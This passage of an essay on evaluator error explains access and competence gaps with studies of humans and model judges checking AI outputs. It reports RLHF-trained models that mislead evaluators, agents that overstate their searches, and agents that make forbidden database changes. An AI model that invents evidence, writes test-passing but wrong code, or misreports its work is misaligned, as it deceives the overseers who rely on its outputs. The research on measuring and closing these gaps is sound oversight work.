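Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so this looks like the harder version of the median problem, where approval goes up but the work doesn't get better. Guessing at random between two answers gives an error rate of 50%. The readers' error rate was slightly below that before training and above it after training with the task-specific reward.

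Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two reading set-ups and for 90% of the programmers, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the result. However, there were only ten programmers, and their result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The evaluators also didn't put in less effort. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

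Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on true correctness and repeated the human study on 160 of the questions. This time correctness improved, and false approvals rose far less. Readers often said they were unsure, because the model had learned to pick the right answer but not to argue for it convincingly. This result is the paper's best evidence that the flawed rewards caused the problem, since reinforcement learning without them did not have the same effect.

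### What the trained models learned to do

The reading model invented evidence even before RLHF, but evaluators often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more convincing. When asked about the effects of open-access publishing, the trained model invented a quotation full of dollar figures, and the evaluator accepted the wrong answer because of the statistics. The model also quoted selectively. Both versions wrongly argued that the Belphins, beings in a story, were an alien race rather than robots. An evaluator noticed that the original model's quotation did not support this, but accepted the trained model's quotations as the evidence needed.

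The arguments also became more consistent. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, so anyone who read to the end could see that the argument was flawed. The trained model defended one answer throughout and made subtler errors of cause and effect.

In the programming task, the model learned to write wrong programs that pass the tests people write. In one example, the evaluator preferred the trained model's program, which passed every test the evaluator tried, to the original model's program, which failed the first one. On the fuller set of tests in APPS, the trained model's program did worse, passing only 26.8% compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

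The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching. Evaluators who could not follow the logic relied on tests instead, which these programs often passed. The programs also contained fewer of the signs of error that evaluators looked for first, such as code that reads past the end of a list.

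Training rewarded programs that passed two easy tests, and such programs tend to pass other easy tests. The loss of readability is harder to explain because the tests did not measure style. It may have been a side effect of patching code until the easy cases worked.

Wen and colleagues tested whether the false approvals could be found by examining the model instead of its outputs. They used a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. It did little better than guessing on the programs from the RLHF-trained model, although similar probes had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately sabotaged.

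### Separating skill from time

The programmers had a problem statement, a program and a way to run it. Their checks were too weak, and a better tester would have written harder ones. But they spent an average of 558 of their 600 seconds on the trained model's programs, so some of them may have known what to try next and run out of time. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill or the time limit, so their results can't separate lack of skill from lack of time.

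The readers' problem is more likely time than skill. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,750 words, which takes 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A reader with three minutes gets through about a fifth of it. The dataset's answer key came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so people can answer these questions if they can read the whole passage. Giving the readers twenty minutes would probably have removed many of their errors, even with no extra training.

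A time limit also gives the model some control over what the evaluator reads. Suppose one sentence in the passage settles the question, and the evaluator only has time to read a fifth of the passage. If she picks that fifth at random, she has a 20% chance of seeing the sentence. She can improve her chances by searching for key words or by reading around the model's quotations. But if the model has chosen its quotations to support a wrong answer, they may lead her away from the sentence. With fifteen minutes, she could read the whole passage and would find it anyway.

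A time limit is therefore a distinct cause of bad feedback. The reader, like the engineer with forty other migrations to check, has neither a competence gap nor an access gap as defined, but she has to guess about whatever she doesn't read.

### The story that the reward model never saw

The reading experiment has a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, never the passage. The models could therefore reward correct answers only by how the arguments sounded. The original paper's list of training inputs also omits the passage.

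The model in training had little more information, because the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the question, and in 86–88% of cases it judged that they did not. When they reran the original training, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

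They then repaired the set-up for the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can take in much longer text, gave both models the full story, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy now rose along with reward, from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues' results don't support their claim, made at one point, that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original pattern. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, so the change of model or prompt must also have mattered. Their criterion is also narrow, because a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays the same can mislead people just as well.

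The original researchers replied that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check long articles in the time they have. That is true of many evaluators, but a reward model that has never seen the story has less information than a person with three minutes to search it. The reading models were trained under an access gap, so the rise in false approvals on that task is weak evidence about skill or time. Judges in some debate experiments were also deliberately kept from seeing the same dataset's passages, but they had other aids, such as a tool that verified quotations.

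The programming result is better supported. The reward came from running the code, and its weakness was that it used two easy tests, which resembles what the evaluators did. But the training code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which Chandna and colleagues suggest may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not retrain the programming model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

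No one appears to have repeated the full experiment, with human evaluators before and after RLHF, on a stronger model. The Llama 3.1 rerun covered one of the three set-ups, used another small model and involved no evaluators. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

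### How well experts judge current models

Most research on current models measures evaluators at a single point rather than before and after training, so it can't show whether training has made models more misleading. It does give some idea of how much an evaluator can catch.

The most direct measurement comes from medicine, where Biro and colleagues (2025) asked primary care physicians to review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, with errors in some of the drafts. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unchanged, and 75% of the physicians rated the drafts as safe. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. Physicians presumably know enough to answer routine messages, so inattention or haste may explain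 more of these misses than lack of knowledge does.

A larger study covers newer models but has no answer key. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. Each physician judged questions from their own specialty and rated each pair of answers on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness. The median time to read both answers and give all five ratings was 127 seconds, or about 25 seconds per rating.

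Physicians who judged the same pair gave ratings within one point of each other, on a five-point scale, 74% to 77% of the time. But two people choosing points at random would do so 52% of the time, and more often if they favoured the middle of the scale. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the ratings and only 0.09 on ease of verification.

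Physicians also tended to favour longer answers. When its answer was the longer one, every system won more comparisons on accuracy than it lost. This could be a bias, but a longer answer may also include a detail the physician was right to want. Without an answer key, nobody can tell which. OpenEvidence came out ahead on all five ratings, but the result calls for some caution because the company supplied most of the questions and ran the survey.

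Expertise could not make up for missing information here either. Two thirds of the physicians were assigned to see the answers without their citations, yet they still had to say which one had better sources. Similarly, when *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested model judges on agents that work with health records, medical specialisation did not reliably help, but access to what the record system had actually returned was essential.

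In science, careful judgement takes far longer than two minutes. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Some came from the papers' human reviewers and the others from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists spent 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism, deciding whether each one was correct, whether it mattered and whether the evidence supported it.

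The scientists scored GPT-5.2's criticisms at 60.0% on all three criteria combined, against 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. They also judged that the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer did. The scientists' ratings served as the standard, so their error rate is unknown, but the study gives a sense of how much work it takes to check a single technical claim. An evaluator who has three minutes for a whole answer can't check claims this carefully.

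Experts may disagree even when they take their time. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports, with five experts on each pair. A model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other. The estimate is rough because there were only ten pairs, but it suggests that a developer who trains on one expert's verdict per report is training partly on that expert's taste.

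Experts also skip checks that they know how to do. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), only one of ten domain experts set out to check whether an AI system's citations were correct, though others found wrong ones by accident. Scholars already know how to look up a reference, so teaching them would change little. Training a model on the verdicts of the other nine experts would do little to reward correct references.

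There is more evidence about whether developers trust AI-generated code than about how accurately they judge it. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites a Stack Overflow poll in which 46% of developers distrusted AI output and 33% trusted it. Distrust may make reviewers test code more carefully or reject good code along with bad. The poll can't show which, because respondents did not judge any programs.

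### What non-experts can catch

Non-experts do not always judge advice badly. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), 300 people rated medical answers, some from doctors and some from GPT-3, now a very old model. Answers that physicians had marked as inaccurate scored about as well as the doctors' answers. The participants in *But it sounded confident* (2026) did better, often recognising inaccurate advice from a chatbot. Accuracy affected their trust more than anything else the researchers varied, and whether the advice sounded confident or tentative made little difference.

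The two results are compatible if some errors were easier to spot than others. A layperson's K contains some medical checks, so most people would question advice to ignore severe chest pain, but few would notice a wrong dose. Training on their feedback would discourage the first kind of error but not the second.

Access to a capable model does not by itself make up for a lack of judgement. In a randomised trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), people who consulted a language model about a medical scenario identified the relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The researchers attribute this to the way people and models interact. Some of the failures may therefore have come from what users told the model rather than from how they judged its answers.

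## How to tell which gap is at work

A single verdict does not show which gap produced it. To find out, researchers have to change what the evaluators see, or who they are, and measure whether accuracy improves.

### The four-cell test

The two engineers and two salespeople in the database example form the basic experiment. A researcher collects outputs and establishes which ones are correct. She recruits novices and experts, then gives half of each group a partial view and the rest the full view. All four groups judge the same outputs. Nobody judges an output twice, because a person who has read the logs can't forget them when she goes back to the report.

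Let A(s, v) be the accuracy of evaluators with skill s (N for novice, E for expert) and view v (P for partial, F for full). The numbers below are invented.

| | Partial view | Full view |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55% | 65% |
| Expert | 60% | 95% |

Three formulas summarise the table:

Access loss at skill s = A(s, F) − A(s, P)

Competence loss with view v = A(E, v) − A(N, v)

Interaction = A(E, F) − A(E, P) − A(N, F) + A(N, P)

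The access loss is 10 points for novices and 35 for experts. The competence loss is 5 points with the partial view and 30 with the full one. The full view alone adds 10 points and expertise alone adds 5, but together they add 40. The extra 25 points (95 − 60 − 65 + 55) are the interaction, which is the improvement that appears only when both factors change.

We would expect a positive interaction when the missing evidence takes skill to read, like the 4,000 warnings in the migration log. The interaction can also be negative. Suppose the agent's report contained a clue that only an engineer would notice, and the log stated in plain English that records were missing. Then an engineer would catch the fault from the report alone, and a non-engineer would catch it from the log, so giving the engineer the log would add little.

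The test needs many judgements. With 100 independent judgements in each cell, the 95% margin of error on the interaction is about 17 points, so an interaction of 25 points would be distinguishable from zero. The margin on the novices' 10-point gain is about 14 points, so the same experiment could not show that the logs help novices. Four times as many judgements would halve both margins. Published experiments tend to fill only some of the cells, as several reading experiments on debate do.

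It also helps to run the formulas on false approvals as well as accuracy, because an evaluator who approves everything will be right 90% of the time if 90% of the outputs are good.

### Why the loss has no single correct split

The share of the 40-point loss attributed to access depends on which change the company makes first. If it gives its novices the full view first, accuracy rises from 55% to 65%, so access accounts for 10 points, and replacing the novices with experts adds the other 30. If it hires the experts first, accuracy rises from 55% to 60%, and the full view then adds 35 points, all of which are attributed to access. Both calculations are right, and they differ by the 25 points that the company gains only by making both changes.

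One compromise is to average the two orders, which assigns 22.5 points to access and 17.5 to competence. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of average to divide the value of an AI's prediction among the facts that went into it. The average treats both factors evenly, but no company would see a 22.5-point improvement from widening the view.

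A developer deciding what to change should look at the gains available from her current position. If her evaluators are novices with a partial view and she can make only one change, giving them the logs adds 10 points, while switching to experts adds 5. If she already employs experts, giving them the logs adds 35. She can read these gains off the four cells, but a single percentage "due to access" would hide them.

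### Comparing an evaluator with an ideal reasoner

Another approach replaces the expert with a calculation of how accurate anyone could be with this view. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) developed a version of this approach for experiments on charts in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*. Their ideal reasoner knows how often each outcome occurs and how outcomes relate to what the chart shows. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the answer with the best expected score.

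Three quantities matter:

- **R_∅**, the ideal reasoner's score without the view
- **R_V**, its score with the view
- **B**, the score of the actual evaluator

Suppose an agent performs 100 migrations and 30 are faulty. In 10 of the faulty cases the report contradicts itself, and in the other 20 it reads just like a report on a flawless migration. Without seeing any reports, the ideal reasoner approves everything and is right 70% of the time. With the reports, it rejects the 10 contradictory ones and is right 80% of the time. A real evaluator notices only 4 of the contradictions, rejects those migrations, approves the rest and is right 74% of the time.

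Her total shortfall from perfect accuracy then splits in two:

1 − B = (1 − R_V) + (R_V − B)

The first part, 20 points, is an access gap, because nobody could remove it by reading the same reports more carefully. The second part, 6 points, is a competence gap, because she missed evidence that was in the reports. She achieved 40% of the improvement the reports made possible, since (B − R_∅)/(R_V − R_∅) = 4/10.

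The distance from R_V to perfection can include uncertainty that nobody could resolve. In an example from Wu and colleagues, people decide each day whether to salt a car park. They lose 100 points if it freezes unsalted and 10 if they salt it needlessly. The expected low is always 5°C, but the spread around it varies. An ideal reasoner whose chart shows only the expected low never salts and loses 7.96 points a day on average. If the chart also shows the spread, the reasoner salts on the less certain days and loses an average of 5.69. The better chart therefore saves 2.27 points a day, and the remaining loss is due to uncertainty about the weather. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to calculate the benchmark twice, once for the evaluator's view and once for everything the model saw. Only the difference between the two is an access gap in the strict sense.

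The two parts always add up, but their sizes still depend on whether skill or access is raised first. The benchmark in effect raises skill first, because it measures how much access would help a perfect reasoner. If we treat the experts in the invented table as ideal, a novice is 5 points below the benchmark with the partial view and 30 points below it with the full view. A small shortfall may therefore mean that the evaluator is skilled, or that her view limits how much skill can help.

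#### Estimating the benchmark

Outside invented examples, nobody knows exactly how a view relates to the truth. Guo and colleagues estimate this by training a statistical model to predict known answers from the contents of the view. If the model misses something, the estimate will understate how informative the view is. Advani's word-frequency classifier, which scored 0.83 against the best AI judge's 0.64, can serve as a crude benchmark of this kind. It suggests that at least 0.19 of the judge's shortfall came from failing to use the text. The remaining 0.17 could come from missing evidence or from the limits of counting words.

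The same method can test one piece of evidence at a time. If D stands for the evaluator's decisions and V for the evidence, then

Added value of V = R(D ∪ V) − R(D)

where R is the ideal reasoner's score with the information in brackets. If V was in her view and adds a lot to her decisions, she overlooked it. If V was outside her view, she was missing something useful.

Guo and colleagues applied this to data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes. People's unaided decisions carried about 15% of the available information value, and an AI's predictions carried about 65%. When people could see those predictions, their decisions carried only about 30%. They could have reached 65% by copying the AI, so access to its predictions was not the problem. People underused some clues, including a flickering face. The available information was counted using only the two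 sets of judgements and seven features that researchers labelled by hand, so the videos may have contained more information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise defines the value of AI advice by its best possible use, and notes that people may misread it or give it the wrong weight.

Some competence failures are easy to repair. Suppose an evaluator scores reports from 0 to 100 and approves any that score above 50. She scores contradictory reports at about 60 and the others at about 90, so she approves both kinds even though her scores separate them perfectly. The developer can fix this by raising the threshold to 75, without teaching her anything. Wu and colleagues call this kind of failure *optimisation loss*, and distinguish it from *belief loss*, where the evaluator responds the same way to different views.

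Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, draw a similar distinction for people who choose between their own answer and an AI's. Someone can follow the AI too often or too rarely, or about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. Telling her how accurate the AI is might correct how often she follows it, but would not help her recognise which answers are wrong.

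#### What the evaluator was told

The benchmark is fair only if the evaluator had the information the ideal reasoner needs. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed, but only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one condition. Participants need some idea of how often each outcome occurs and how the researchers will score their decisions. In the migration example, approving the 90 reports without contradictions maximises accuracy. If the scoring penalises a false approval five times as heavily as a false rejection, the ideal reasoner rejects all 90. An evaluator who has to guess the penalties may look incompetent only because her guess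 differs from the researcher's scoring.

For the same reason, a single wrong verdict is weak evidence of a competence gap. An engineer who approves one of the 20 undetectable failures has made the best decision available to her.

What counts as part of the view is not always obvious. In a house-price experiment by Guo and colleagues, participants saw a rating of each house's materials and finish, but the researchers had renamed it "Feature Y" and changed its scale. An ideal reasoner that knows how Feature Y relates to price can use it, so the benchmark treats a participant's failure to use it as a lack of competence. But a one-line label would have solved most of the problem, much as supplying a missing document would close an access gap. A researcher has to decide in advance which background knowledge belongs to the evaluator and which belongs to the view.

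### The lens model

Psychologists have separated the limits of the evidence from the limits of the judge for decades. They use the *lens model*, which Egon Brunswik introduced in the 1950s. A judge sees several *cues*, such as features of a biopsy slide, and estimates something she can't see, such as how long the patient will live. The researcher fits two linear models to the same cues. One predicts the truth and the other predicts the judge's estimates. The lens model equation then breaks down her accuracy:

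r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

- **r_a** is the correlation between her estimates and the truth.
- **R_e** is how well the cues predict the truth.
- **G** is how closely the predictions of the two models agree, which shows whether she gives the cues the right weights.
- **R_s** is how consistently she applies her own weights.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained.

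R_e measures how well the cues available to the judge predict the outcome, while G and R_s measure how well she uses those cues. If she weighted them perfectly and consistently, G and R_s would both be 1 and her accuracy would equal R_e.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) gathered results for 259 tasks from 78 papers. The averages were r_a = 0.55, R_e = 0.79, G = 0.81, R_s = 0.80 and C = 0.05. Perfect use of the cues would have raised the average correlation from 0.55 to about 0.79. By this rough measure, judges' own errors lowered the correlation slightly more (0.24) than the limits of the cues did (0.21).

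R_e covers only the cues that researchers recorded, and only linear relationships. In tasks where judges had to find the cues themselves, C averaged 0.13, compared with 0.03 where researchers supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth take this as a sign that the judges used information the researchers had left out. R_e alone can therefore understate how much information a judge had.

Accuracy alone doesn't show which gap is at work. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) includes a study in which three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides. The correlation between their ratings and the patients' survival was −0.001. The slides may have contained no information about survival, or the pathologists may have misread them. We would need R_e to distinguish these explanations.

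### Testing information and capability in separate experiments

In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) draw a distinction close to that between access and competence gaps. A person and an AI can reach different answers because they have different information (*information asymmetry*) or because they process the same information differently (*capability asymmetry*). The researchers tested each in a separate experiment.

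In the first, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses. Everyone saw the address, size and number of rooms, and 48 participants also saw a photograph. The AI was trained on the same written facts and never saw the photographs. For each house, participants made an estimate, saw the AI's estimate, and then gave a final answer. The table shows the average error.

| | Without photo | With photo |
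|---|---|---|
| Participant's first estimate | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Final answer after seeing the AI's estimate | $160,095 | $148,009 |

The AI's own average error was $163,080. People with photographs beat it by a statistically significant margin, and people without them did not.

These four numbers are also a real example of a negative interaction. The photograph reduced the error by $50,772 when people worked alone, but by only $12,086 once they had seen the AI's estimate. The two kinds of help overlapped, so adding their separate effects would overstate their combined effect.

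In the second experiment, 144 people classified the same 15 distorted images of everyday things such as dogs and cars. The researchers varied which AI gave advice. Both AIs got 4 of the 15 images wrong, but one had been trained to do well on images that people find difficult. People working alone were wrong about 30% of the time. Their error rate was 24.7% with the ordinary AI and 14.6% with the one trained on what people find difficult.

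This result suggests that the competence gap between an evaluator and a model depends partly on which mistakes the model makes. The two groups of participants were about equally skilled and the two AIs were equally accurate on these images, but people corrected one AI much more successfully because they could recognise its mistakes. A four-cell test should therefore use outputs from the model that the evaluators will supervise. The effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the images so that the two AIs made different mistakes.

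Hemmer and colleagues did not vary skill in the first experiment or access to information in the second, so their results can't show how the two interact. In the house-price task, the person had information the model lacked, whereas an evaluator with an access gap has less information than the model.

### Where these tests fail

Every method here requires the correct answers, but researchers who don't have them sometimes use an expert's opinion instead. One study in the review by Kaufmann and colleagues compared 13 physicians' ratings of heart failure with the judgement of a single physician. The correlation of 0.62 measures only agreement, so all of them could have been wrong. In a four-cell test, treating the verdicts of full-view experts as the truth makes their accuracy 100% by definition and hides any mistakes they share. Researchers can avoid this by planting faults, as Smyth and colleagues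 did in their file-review tasks, but planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Sometimes no expert is available, so the expert half of the table stays empty. A developer can still show novices more evidence, but a small gain would not show that access is unimportant. In the invented case, novices gain 10 points from evidence that gives an expert 35. The ideal-reasoner benchmark can help if the truth becomes known later, for example when a program fails in use.

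A job title doesn't guarantee expertise either. Karelaia and Hogarth found no significant difference in accuracy between participants classed as experts and those classed as novices. The experts' tasks were somewhat less predictable, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Still, a researcher should test her experts on full-view cases with known answers before relying on their judgments.

The gaps are hardest to tell apart when an evaluator doesn't know that evidence is missing. She won't ask for it, and her confidence doesn't show whether she has enough. Someone who estimates a whole country's temperature from ten thermometers in one town may feel sure of a badly wrong answer because the readings agree closely. Researchers can make the same mistake, because the "full" view contains only what they thought to include. If the import program had skipped records without printing a warning, and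 nobody had included the old database in the full view, the engineer would have approved the migration in either condition, and the measured access loss would have been zero. When experts with the full view do badly when scored against reliable answers, researchers should check for missing evidence before concluding that the task is too hard for them.

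## Showing evaluators the missing evidence

The engineer who sees only the migration report needs more evidence. The company can give her the agent's log, check the new database and tell her the result, or let her query the database herself. It can also ask for her verdict a month later, after customers have tried to log in. In each case someone has to decide what she sees, and a bad decision leaves her with a new access gap.

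### Logs and tool outputs

A tool log contains what the agent asked each tool to do and what the tool returned. It is weak evidence if the agent controls it. In the CUDA example, the agent could suppress error messages, so the evaluator saw only what the agent had left visible. To prevent this, a developer can have the software that runs the agent record every call.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) uses such recordings to score agents by fixed rules, without a model judge. The test data come from a simulated company with 72 people and nine systems, including chat, email and a wiki. One question was whether a wiki page involving an employee called Jamie had appeared on a particular day. It had, but the agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered that it hadn't and named a page by a colleague as the relevant one. The agent had never opened the page that would have settled the question.

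Flynt gave the question and the agent's written answer to two other models. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.90 and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. Kimi-K2.6 praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence is the wiki software). It could only have taken this claim from the agent's own account.

GroundEval gave the answer itself 0, because it was wrong, and gave the agent's trajectory 0.273. It calculates the trajectory score by comparing the recorded tool calls with a list of items that a proper search should cover, eleven in this case. On questions about whether something happened, the trajectory counts for 70% of the combined score:

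0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191

Agents that break access rules have this score multiplied by (1 − v)², where v is their violation rate. This agent broke none.

The two judges had an access gap because they saw neither the tool log nor the correct answer. Flynt did not repeat the test after showing them the log. The case therefore shows that an answer's prose is not enough to judge it by, but not that fixed rules beat a model judge with the same evidence. It is also a single answer, chosen as an illustration.

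Even a reviewer who doesn't know the right answer can see from the tool calls in the log that the agent never opened the page, so its answer was unsupported whether or not it was true. Flynt calls a true answer reached from invalid evidence *state-invalid correct*. For example, an agent might search one of the three places where a company files its incident reports, find nothing, and correctly say that no report exists. An evaluator who checks only the answer will reward the agent even though it never searched the other two places.

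Someone still has to write the rules for where the agent should have looked. GroundEval drafts them by observing one run of the agent, and a person then corrects the draft. If the agent never used the email system during that run, the draft won't include email, and the reviewer has to notice the omission. The log can also be incomplete. If a developer pastes a document into the agent's instructions, no tool call retrieves it, so a well-supported answer may look like a guess.

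### When the judge has the log

A judge who gets the log may still misread it. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents through 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, the benchmark Advani also used to study false claims of success. In some, the customer asks for something that company policy forbids, such as cancelling a non-cancellable booking, and the agent has to refuse.

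The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read each conversation along with the tool calls. When Im ran it twice on the same conversation, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so a developer who tested only its consistency would have thought it excellent. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with an answer key, only 56.2% of the time. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed.

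To find out who was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations by hand. The agent had made a forbidden change to the data in 11 of them, and 55 were entirely correct. Im classifies evaluators by the information they can use, and the table shows how each evaluator did on these two groups.

| Evaluator | Information available | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
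|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Conversation and tool calls | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | The same, plus the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Conversation and tool calls | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same, plus the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Write check | Whether the data should change, and whether it did | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark scoring | Full answer key and final database | 0 | 9 |

Without the policy, GPT-4.1-mini had evidence that the agent had cancelled a booking but could not reliably determine that the cancellation was forbidden. This was an access gap, because the agent had the policy. Even when given the policy, GPT-4.1-mini approved all 11 forbidden changes, so the remaining gap was one of competence.

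GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger reasoning model, caught all 11 once it had the policy, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 correct conversations. A judge that rejected everything would catch all 11 too, so the policy seems to have made this judge stricter but not much better at telling good work from bad. Newer models may use the policy better.

#### A view that someone cut too short

Im also tested a safeguard in which a second model, the verifier, reviews each change before the agent makes it. The verifier received the last 20 messages of the conversation, each cut to 800 characters. If this extract exceeded 6,000 characters, it shrank to 8 messages.

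In one conversation, the agent drafted a legitimate change to a customer's order. The change was allowed only if the order was pending, and the order's status appeared at character 950 of a 1,304-character tool result. The verifier rejected the change five times, and its last four rejections stated that the conversation didn't confirm the status. The safeguard then blocked the change and ended the conversation. In another conversation, the extract left out the messages where the customer proved her identity, and the agent eventually gave up on a legitimate cancellation and return.

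The full log existed in both cases, so the engineers created the access gap by setting the limits. This gap led to false rejections, whereas a hidden error message leads to false approvals. Long tool results were common enough for this to matter, since 59.4% of all tool results in the retail conversations exceeded 800 characters. Overall, the safeguards did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. Im traced the fault in only these two conversations, so nobody knows how much of that result it explains. A longer extract would have prevented both failures, although a log can also be too long to read.

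### Independent checks of the environment state

The benchmark scoring in the table is based on the database, not the conversation, so an agent can't pass just by saying it did the task. But the check has to use data that the agent doesn't fill in. If the migration agent writes the number of transferred records into a summary table, and the check reads that table, the company is still relying on the agent's own report.

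Checking the state also requires knowing what it should be, and a real airline doesn't have an answer key for every call the way a benchmark does for every task. Im therefore tried the write check in the table, which takes much less work. For each type of request, someone records whether the data should change at all, and a program then checks whether it did.

The write check caught all 11 forbidden changes, but this was guaranteed, because Im counted a change among the 11 only if the task called for no change. A fairer test is the 53 conversations in which the human labellers thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. The write check caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent was supposed to change something and did, but it made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time. The check would not flag a refund of $900 instead of $90. It would also miss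 the faulty migration, since the database was supposed to change and did.

The full answer key did better, catching 40 of the 53, but it also failed 9 of the 55 correct conversations. This may be because the benchmark requires a specific list of actions as well as a specific final state, and an agent can sometimes serve the customer properly in another way. With the sample weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations, the benchmark agreed with the human labels 76.6% of the time, the write check 66.4% and GPT-4.1-mini 49.6%.

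An agent can break the policy and still leave the database in the correct final state. Im cites work on the airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even when the final database was correct. For example, an agent might change a booking without first checking who is asking, and the database would still be correct if the caller was the passenger. To catch this, an evaluator needs the log as well as the final database.

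The human labels are imperfect too, because the two labellers often disagreed about what counted as a violation even with full access to the policy and the records. They worked at the same organisation and knew the policies, yet they agreed on whether the agent had complied in only 65% of conversations. Agreement rose to 74.2% after they met to align their criteria.

### Evaluators who run their own checks

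An engineer who can query the database herself can choose each check based on what she found in the last one, which she can't do with a prepared set of evidence.

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe model judges that work in this way. An ordinary judge produces a verdict from an output x and whatever context C the developer supplies:

verdict = J(x, C)

The judges in the survey repeat three steps before they decide. At step t the judge chooses a check a_t on the basis of what it knows so far, s_t. It receives a result o_t, and then it updates what it knows:

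s_(t+1) = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)

After the last check, it forms a verdict from everything it has gathered. In the migration example, a_1 might be "count the records in both databases" and o_1 would be 200,000 and 196,000. The difference between the counts suggests what to check next.

You et al. want such judges to find two kinds of missing evidence: the state of the environment, such as the contents of a file or the result of running code, and facts that the judge doesn't know, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. Looking up the dose fills a gap in the judge's knowledge, so giving a judge tools can narrow a competence gap as well as an access gap. However, You et al. compared five of these judges on three benchmarks and found no consistent advantage. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a judge agrees with people's preferences between answers, which may not require much outside evidence.

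#### Evidence that doesn't exist yet

Sometimes the full log lacks the evidence because the relevant situation never came up. For example, a record of a hundred pleasant phone calls doesn't show how an agent treats an angry customer.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, studied this problem in a life-simulation game about a family of five. They wrote 32 criteria for the characters' behaviour, such as whether a character follows through on a household request. One judge read a log of an ordinary session, and another could search the log. A third judge joined the game as a family member and set up the situations it needed. It might ask another character to fetch a coffee and watch whether it arrived. All three used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini.

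| | Reads the log | Searches the log | Joins the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria on which the judge reached a verdict | 56% | 54% | 92% |
| Agreement with human labels | 33% | 40% | 70% |
| Human-labelled failures identified | 8% | 32% | 60% |

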